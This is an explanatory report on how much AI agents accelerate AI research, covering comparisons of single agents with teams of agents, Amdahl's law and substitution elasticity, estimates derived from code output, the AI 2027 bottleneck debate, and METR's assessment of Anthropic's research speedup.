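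Decomposed research has one advantage over Ought's relay because the same researcher specifies and reviews all the subtasks, and so can remember what happened in the earlier ones. But the next agent learns what the researcher remembers only if the specification includes it, and longer specifications make each handoff take longer. The researcher also never learns what an agent noticed but left out of its report. An AI orchestrator could keep track of more of this, but the scheme reserves that job for people.

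### One agent or a team

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared one AI agent doing a whole task with a team splitting it. They show how much dividing the task helps or hurts the work, but they don't measure human handoff time, because AI systems usually do the dividing in these teams.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with single agents and teams given the same tools and the same total number of steps. The table shows how the success rates of the worst and best team designs differed from a single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

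| Type of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line jobs | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The financial tasks are easy to split up. A single agent searched one source after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough of them, while a team could divide the search. With one agent coordinating the others, the success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent. In Minecraft, each action changes which actions are possible next. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished in three turns. A team used one agent to study the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. Their messages used up steps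 the team needed for the work. The single agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the best teams 35 per cent.

AI research contains both kinds of work, but its coding is closer to software repair, where every team design did slightly worse than a single agent. That result is weak because Kim and colleagues tested each combination on only 20 problems from that benchmark. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the latter succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less room for improvement and coordination still added as much overhead. All of their models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would exceed that success rate on more tasks.

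Some of the reported advantage of teams comes from extra computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies that compared teams of agents with single agents. Many had let the single agent answer only once, while the team called the model many times. The team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it had no advantage once the single agent could answer several times and take the most common answer. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent.

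Similarly, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, using the same amount of reasoning for both. The single agents did as well or better, except when the researchers damaged the text the agents had to use.

Splitting a task doesn't always help, even when each subtask has an exact specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with machine-checked proofs of their correctness. Splitting the proof into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 considerably, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better when one agent worked straight through. On larger programs, the split version showed signs that it could keep improving over hundreds of model calls.

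### When splitting helps a single line of work

A long sequence of dependent steps can still benefit from splitting if an agent gets worse as its record of earlier work grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes this with a model much like the one above. If each handoff lowers the chance of success by $h$, and each further step by the same agent raises its error rate by $a$, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/a}$. If the agent's error rate doesn't rise, splitting never helps.

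In a bookkeeping test of the model, a small language model had to work through up to 100 transactions, some of which referred back to amounts from up to twelve steps earlier. A single agent made errors in about 3 per cent of steps at the start and in 71 per cent once it had accumulated the most text. In the split version, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions with a short note from the previous agent.

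| Number of transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The formula gave a best length of 4.8 transactions, close to the five Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. Longer notes appeared to lose less information, but the measurements were too noisy to show this clearly. The model was also weak, and its error rate rose unusually fast. Anchan and Sen expect that with models that handle long texts better, splitting will help only on longer tasks, which again suggests that the best subtask becomes longer as AI improves.

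The design of the split matters a great deal. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which GPT-5 had to work out investors' results from long price tables. Splitting the work automatically raised the score by at most 6.6 points, but a split designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, raised it from 57 to 96.5. They also cite a system that solved a million-move puzzle without an error by giving each move to a fresh agent. This worked because the positions of the discs contained everything the next agent needed to know, but few research projects have a state that people can write down so completely.

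In the sparse attention project, the laboratory could easily split the three hours of analysis, since three agents can examine three sets of documents under nearly the same specification. The ten hours of coding would be hard to split well because each repair depends on what earlier attempts revealed. If the laboratory kept the coding as one subtask and split only the analysis into three, each round would have four handoffs and the speedup would be 1.80. This isn't possible under a one-hour limit, because the laboratory would have to cut the coding into ten pieces.

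## Whether abundant work can make up for scarce work

So far, every round of the example project has contained the same 13 hours' worth of coding and analysis, however abundant that work became. Real researchers would do more of the abundant work to reduce the scarce work, for example by writing extra code for smaller trials or early bug checks. Amdahl's law does not account for this substitution.

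### The substitution formula

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose a researcher originally spends a share $a$ of the time on work that AI can speed up, and AI makes that work $s$ times as fast. If the researcher then divides the time between the two kinds of work as productively as possible, the overall speedup is

$$R = \left[a\,s^{\sigma-1} + (1-a)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

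Jones (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, says that how far AI can accelerate any field depends mainly on much the same three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

When σ is 0, each unit of progress needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work. Both exponents become −1, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, $1/(a/s + 1 - a)$. When σ is 1, the outer exponent would be 1/0, so the result is the limit as σ approaches 1. Near that value, $s^{\sigma-1}$ is approximately $1 + (\sigma-1)\ln s$, which makes the bracket approximately $1 + a(\sigma-1)\ln s$. Raising that to the power $1/(\sigma-1)$ gives $e^{a \ln s}$, or $s^a$, in the limit. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the researcher keeps spending the same share of time on each kind of work.

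If the sped-up work originally took half the time, the formula gives these speedups:

| σ | Work 10 times as fast | Work 100 times as fast | Instant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 5.50 | 50.5 | no limit |

The speed-up has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but it can be well above Amdahl's. When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is the square of Amdahl's. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes growth models with the same property, in which slow improvement in human labour holds back the whole economy because the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

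In the example project, coding and analysis take 13 of 24 hours. If agents do this work ten times as fast, the speedup is 1.95 at σ = 0, 2.52 at 0.5 and 3.48 at 1. The speedup at 0.5 requires agents to do 26 hours' worth of coding and analysis per round instead of 13, and the extra work to cut everything else from 11 hours to 6.9. A researcher could manage that by using the additional code to halve the 8-hour experiment. At σ = 1, agents would do 37 hours' worth, and everything else would have to fit into 3.2 hours. If people still needed their 3 hours for planning and judgement, the experiment would have to finish in about ten minutes. A value around 0.5 is therefore easier to believe than 1, at least for this project.

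Decomposed research gains less from substitution, because each additional subtask also takes up a person's time. A one-hour subtask takes an agent six minutes and a person another 15, so the work goes 2.9 times as fast (60/21) instead of ten times. At that rate, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 increases the speedup only from 1.54 to 1.65, and even σ = 1 gives just 1.77.

### What eight times as much code implies

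In July 2026 Kwa used the formula to estimate the researcher speedup at Anthropic. The company had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, roughly the median answer of the people he asked, and that AI gave no help with the other half. With σ = 1, researchers still spend half their time coding, so the eightfold increase must come entirely from faster coding. The researcher speedup is then $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83.

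For other values of σ, the coding speed $s$ is unknown, because researchers may also have changed how long they spend on coding. If they divide their time optimally, the share that goes to coding is $a\,s^{\sigma-1}/R^{\sigma-1}$. Code output therefore grows by the factor

$$M = \frac{s^{\sigma}}{R^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting $M$ to 8 and combining this with the substitution formula gives both unknowns:

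| σ | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes, because two effects nearly cancel, as METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains. When σ is low, researchers move their time away from coding, so coding must have become far more than eight times as fast to produce the observed output, but the extra code adds less value. When σ is high, part of the increase comes from longer hours of coding, but the extra code adds more value. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of the speedup is approximately

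$$a(1-a)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. For a fourfold increase in code, the estimate would shift by about 11 per cent for each unit of σ. The result depends much more on the original share of coding, which Kwa kept at half for simplicity. At σ = 1, the speedup is 1.87 if that share was 30 per cent and 3.48 if it was 60 per cent.

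Kwa's calculation is also evidence against a strict ceiling. If σ were 0, every line of code would need a fixed amount of other work. Researchers who spent no time on coding could at most double that other work, so code output could at most double, however fast the agents were. Kwa puts σ at 0.5 or above, since a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times as fast and now takes less than 17 per cent of researchers' time. Anthropic could replace this guess with a measurement, because Cunningham (2025) shows how to calculate σ from the time shares before and after the arrival of AI.

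All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may write more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, code from developers who could use AI was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in Anthropic's output per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. With that figure, Kwa got researcher speedups of 1.84 to 2.08 from a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, compared with 2.33 to 2.66 without the correction for wordiness. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times within two quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise.

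People also write code that they would not have bothered with before. People at METR have had agents build a display of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa reasons that most people are less than 25 times as fast at writing such code with AI, so if they choose to spend time on it, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code written by hand. This assumes that people spend their time sensibly, and he admits that coding with agents may simply be more fun. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats measured time savings as a soft upper bound on productivity because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem in a survey by asking about gains in value separately from gains in speed.

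Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks a doubling of researcher speed is plausible but objects to concluding so much from one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5-fold. The researcher speedup at σ = 1 would then be about 1.6. The case against a strict ceiling (σ = 0) would also become weak, because under that ceiling code output could at most double if coding used to take half of researchers' time, but could grow 2.5-fold if it took 60 per cent.

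After allowing for these objections, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. This could be too low, since AI probably helps with more than code. If AI makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the figure at σ = 1 rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Greenblatt's guess in April 2026 was about 1.55, with low confidence.

Whatever its exact value, this σ measures how easily coding and the rest of a researcher's own work can substitute for each other. It doesn't measure how far a laboratory can replace chips with additional code.

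### The dispute over AI 2027

The debate that followed *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* in 2025 concerned far larger speedups. The critic's best point was that AI research involves many different activities, and AI may not help with all of them. Suppose there are 200, each making up at least 0.1 per cent of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but doesn't help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1 per cent of the original work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast. Running more copies at higher speed doesn't remove this limit if the copies are bad at those activities. For example, a company whose AI systems choose experiments badly will still need people to choose them.

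The best reply was that the forecast's highest speedups are for an AI system that, by definition, can do the whole job of the best human researcher, so there are no last ten activities left for people. If the system works 30 times as fast as a person, even the activities it does only as well as a person take a thirtieth of the time. A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it down. One of the forecasters, commenting on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, maintained that their analysis took the bottlenecks into account, but stressed how uncertain they were.

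In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic admitted misunderstanding what the forecast meant by a superhuman AI researcher. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long it takes to get from a system that codes superbly to one that can do everything else as well, and each side's argument holds for a different stage.

Decomposed research deliberately stays at the critic's stage, because people keep doing the orchestration. In the example project, orchestration takes them 3 of the original 24 hours. Even if agents and experiments took no time, the project could run at most 8 times faster, unless extra agent work reduced the thinking people had to do. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology lets each chip do more research and leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. Reserving orchestration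 for people limits the second effect.

The forecasters later moved somewhat closer to the critic's view. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model that December, counts computing power for experiments as a separate input, which the earlier timelines model had left out. It also gives smaller speedups before AI fully automates coding, partly because the old model had a bug. In the new model, further improvements in coding matter less and less as the shortage of chips for experiments becomes the main limit.

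One of the forecasters expects this to understate the speedup, because a company with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer chips. It would then be substituting between research topics instead of within a project. But the possible gains in those topics can run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a program that uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency and so can become at most twice as fast. And if training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with a model's basic design, which includes sparse attention.

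### Companies with too little time

Few people have a feel for what researchers could do if they thought fifty times as fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* therefore begins with a company whose researchers have fifty times less time than usual. It compares three imaginary companies that each have 10 million chip-years of computing, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

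| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's usual mix | the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

SlowCorp has enough chips to do a year's worth of NormalCorp's computing in one week, but its staff have only that week to think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results. The post estimates that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress in that week. AutomatedCorp has fully automated its research, and its AI researchers do fifty years of thinking in one year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The post's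 best guess is 20 times as fast. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why SlowCorp would still do so badly, or accept that it would do quite well. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times slower, or if there were a tenth as many of them.

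The two steps may not be symmetrical, though. The post accounts for diminishing returns to staff by giving SlowCorp only five times fewer workers than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp fifty times more. A harder problem is that NormalCorp may already have a good balance of staff and chips, in which case losing staff would hurt it much more than adding staff without more chips would help. Similarly, cutting a farmer's water a hundredfold would greatly reduce the wheat harvest, but increasing it a hundredfold on the same land would hardly help.

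The size of this effect depends on σ. A company can't turn its researchers' spare hours into chips, so the formula for two inputs in fixed supply is slightly different:

$$R = \left[a\,s^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

These figures take the weight of labour, $a$, to be 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and change only the speed of the staff. At σ = 1, staff who are fifty times slower cut progress by a factor of 8.6, and staff who are fifty times faster raise it by the same factor. At σ = 0.5, the slower staff cut progress by a factor of 28, but the faster staff raise it by a factor of only 2.2. So even if SlowCorp would be hopeless, AutomatedCorp might gain little from its faster staff.

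The post replies that today's balance of staff and chips is not special, because the computing power behind AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, and adding labour has remained useful throughout. A commenter objected that the relevant quantity is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which has not grown in the same way because the models grew too. AutomatedCorp could avoid this limit by aiming for a smaller model and running many experiments near its size. The estimate given in the post's defence is that this would forgo a little over four years of progress in methods. But the commenter doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2.

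AutomatedCorp also speeds up everyone, including the people who decide what to try. Research split into short tasks is more like a company that gives its engineers fifty years to work and its directors one, and the thought experiment gives no reason to expect a tenfold gain from such a company.

### From researcher speedup to progress speedup

Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for the speed of researchers and 0.45 for computing power, correspond to σ = 1. They add up to 1 because he assumes that if researchers and experimental computing both grew by the same factor, research progress would too. With computing power fixed, Kwa's researcher speedup of 2.83 speeds up research progress by a factor of $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77. This explains how Anthropic's researchers might have been working more than twice as fast in April 2026, when the company said AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress.

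According to the post by Redwood Research, exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, are also somewhat plausible. A researcher speedup of 4 gives an overall speedup of 2.14 with the preferred exponent, 2.64 with 0.7, and 1.52 with 0.3. The formula is meant only for changes smaller than about thirtyfold.

Strictly, it covers progress in methods. AI capabilities also improve because companies train models on more chips, and Greenblatt credits about a third of all progress to that. Faster researchers don't speed up this third, which explains why the post's estimate for a researcher speedup of 4 is only 1.75:

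$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.14 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

On this fuller account, doubling overall progress takes a researcher speedup of about 5.3 instead of 3.5.

In the example project, people originally worked for 16 of the round's 24 hours and the experiment ran for the other 8. With fast agents and no handoffs, the 16 hours shrink to 4.3, a researcher speedup of 3.7. Greenblatt's exponent turns this into a speedup of 2.06, close to the 1.95 from Amdahl's law. With one-hour subtasks, the 16 hours shrink only to 7.55. The researcher speedup is 2.1, progress in methods is 1.5 times as fast, and overall progress is 1.34 times as fast. The two formulas agree closely partly because of the hours chosen for the example. They differ more if coding and analysis are instant, when Greenblatt's exponent gives 2.5 and Amdahl's law gives 2.18.

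Greenblatt's exponent applies to researchers who each work faster. Hiring more researchers helps much less, because extra people can't shorten a chain of dependent steps and someone has to brief them. If the number of researchers is raised to the power 0.4, the harsh penalty mentioned earlier, having four times as many is equivalent to making each one 1.74 times as fast. Methods then improve 1.36 times as fast, compared with 2.14 times if each researcher worked four times as fast.

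Even a fixed exponent may overstate how much very large numbers of workers help, because it lets them speed up research without limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a bound on how much work can usefully be done in parallel. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested the usual models against growth of a few per cent a year, and that with infinite labour these models predict infinite progress in finite time. But some problems have to be solved in order. They add that it may be impossible to replace one genius with any number of mediocre researchers.

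### Estimates for labour and chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the main attempt to measure σ between research labour and computing power, gives two opposite answers. It uses 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per employee, the two are good substitutes, but a nearly constant ratio means that companies need both.

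Whitfill and Wu first measured compute as raw computing power and estimated σ at 2.58, a value at which chips and labour are easy to substitute for each other. They then measured it as the number of experiments as large as a company's biggest training runs. Models had grown so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still did not shift their spending towards staff, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

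The second estimate uses especially limited data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of the computing power that each company used for research, so they assumed it was a third of the company's training computing in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this in effect assumes the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

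Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on computing power as mixed in September 2026. The two estimates differ over whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them do this better, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate.

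If σ is near zero, even the strict ceiling may be too optimistic. In the example project, the chips are idle for 16 of the 24 hours, and fast agents help by shortening that idle time. A laboratory that already uses those hours to run other projects' experiments has no idle time to shorten. Its individual projects would finish sooner, but with σ at zero the laboratory as a whole would make no more progress than before.

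According to Cunningham and colleagues, the cleanest test would randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

Such a survey would show whether σ is close to zero, but could hardly distinguish 0.5 from 1. With labour weighted at 0.55, doubling the speed of researchers makes progress 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times as fast if σ is 1. The gap becomes large only with large speedups. At the example project's researcher speedup of 3.7, progress would be 1.7 or 2.1 times as fast, and at a speedup of 30, it would be 2.1 or 6.5 times as fast.

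## Speedups measured in real AI research

At Anthropic, the speedup may already be large enough for these differences to matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. A METR researcher who did not work on the assessment inferred that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The company's staff report an even larger gain.

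### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

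METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses them, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or other companies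 may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. The best models also already get most of the questions right on Anthropic's benchmarks, so the scores have little room to rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that research-related abilities are getting harder to measure.

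METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Benchmark scores can rise faster without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

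Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks.

Some evidence from the same company supports this. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration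 of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR found about bottlenecks

METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, states the finding more narrowly, saying that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders can't see how METR examined the time experiments take, or whether it looked at human planning and review separately.

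This finding is compatible with Amdahl's law. Once agents are fast, experiments take up most of a round in the example project, but the laboratory can still speed up the project by buying more chips or designing smaller experiments. METR asked whether the whole company's pace could keep rising, which is a separate question from how one project's hours are divided.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI system, quotes one interviewed employee, a researcher, as saying that ideas and computing power are now the only bottlenecks, and that code no longer is one. This is weak evidence, since it is a second-hand quotation from one person, but it fits what we would expect from the arithmetic of a round when coding becomes fast.

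People also still play a large part in the work. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must have become for AI to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment.

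Models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If training compute is growing no faster than before, all of the extra progress has to come from methods, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Greenblatt's assumption that methods normally supply two thirds of progress gives the size of this effect. If $m$ is the speedup in methods, then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}m + \tfrac{1}{3} = 2, \quad\text{so}\quad m = 2.5$$

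Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas model (σ = 1). Progress in methods then grows with the square root of researcher speed, so researchers have to be 4 to 9 times as fast for methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

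Finally, ideas get harder to find. A company that improves its methods faster uses up the easy improvements faster, and each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this at the old pace. To sustain a faster pace with the same growth in chips, the company has to increase its research work faster too. It can't hire much faster, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, the speedup needs to be about 10, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

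How much this last step adds depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. In a simple model with equal weights, keeping methods improving twice as fast requires research work to grow at twice its old rate, plus the growth rate of computing power for experiments. Suppose a company's staff doubles every year and its computing power for experiments triples. Its research work would then have to grow 12-fold a year (2 × 2 × 3) instead of twofold. Hiring would supply a factor of 2 and AI the other factor of 6. If AI made researchers 4 times as fast at the start, it would have to make them about 8 times as fast after five months and 24 times after a year. These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that METR gives AI a smaller role in late 2025. If AI has been the main cause for only a few months, the speedup it must provide today is much lower than if it has been the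 main cause for a year.

The estimate of twofold progress matters at least as much. The table applies the formula from the previous section, with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, to several of METR's estimates. It attributes only 80 per cent of each increase to AI and leaves out the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| METR's estimate of progress | Progress with AI's share of the increase only | Researcher speedup needed |
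|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 2.52 | 8.7 |

METR's main estimate thus implies a speedup of nearly 4 before that adjustment. A speedup of 10 would require either a larger acceleration or a large correction for harder ideas. Even a speedup of 4 would surprise people who had studied the question. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

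### Who bought the chips

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the 80 per cent itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments need chips as well. A company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power, because otherwise their ideas pile up untested. If Anthropic did this in proportion, both inputs to research grew by the same factor $K$, and progress in methods became

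$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55 per cent of that gain comes from faster researchers and 45 per cent from extra chips. AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from 80 per cent to 0.55 × 80, or 44 per cent. The researcher speedup that METR's main estimate requires also falls, from 3.8 to about 2.1.

It is not publicly known whether Anthropic expanded its experiments this much. Chips for experiments must come from suppliers or from the company's other uses, such as training and serving customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. Barlark reports that Tadepalli acknowledges this, and calculates that the extra cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computing power before AI's share returned to 80 per cent. METR may also have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips, because they would have been much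 less useful to slower researchers. That is a reasonable way to assign causes, but it is less useful for estimating what decomposed research could achieve. A laboratory that splits its research into short tasks can also buy extra chips, but its agents would speed it up less.

### What a twelvefold gain would leave for people

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, a speedup of 12 is possible only if the tasks that still run at their old speed took up at most 1/12, or about 8 per cent, of researchers' work time before.

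A little over 8 per cent of a 40-hour week is 3 hours and 20 minutes. All the meetings, reading, thinking and reviewing that AI has not sped up would have to fit into that time, even if the rest of the week's work took no time at all. If AI made the rest 50 times as fast, the share left for work it has not sped up would fall to 6.5 per cent, and at 20 times as fast, to 3.5 per cent.

In the example project, people originally worked 16 hours per round, 3 of them (19 per cent) on planning and judging. Their speedup can't exceed 16/3, or 5.3, however fast the agents are. A speedup of 12 would mean finishing each round's human and agent work in 80 minutes. Coding and analysis at ten times the old speed would take 78 of those minutes, leaving two minutes to plan an experiment and judge its result.

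Anthropic's researchers may have spent much less of their time on planning than people do in this made-up project. AI may also help them plan, since the company lets its models do more than code, or the researchers may have changed what they do. At σ = 0.5, a researcher can use extra code and analysis to do less of the scarcer work, and tasks that took up to 29 per cent of the old work time could remain at their old speed. But coding and analysis in the example project would then have to become about 64 times as fast.

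Staff may also mean something else by "12 times". Someone who has produced 12 times as many scripts and charts may sincerely report a twelvefold gain, even if many of them would not have been worth making before. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain for an earlier model, Redwood Research judged it very unlikely that the gain was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, which is the strict sense of a researcher speedup. Cotra uses that strict sense for her tenfold figure.

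### How far to trust what staff report

A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on an earlier survey of heavy users among Anthropic's staff. The median reported gain was twofold and the mean was more than threefold, which suggests that a few people reported very large gains. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated.

METR (2026) examined another of these surveys in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the answers gave little evidence about the overall risk because few people had taken part, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and finer options, but noted that people would still find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

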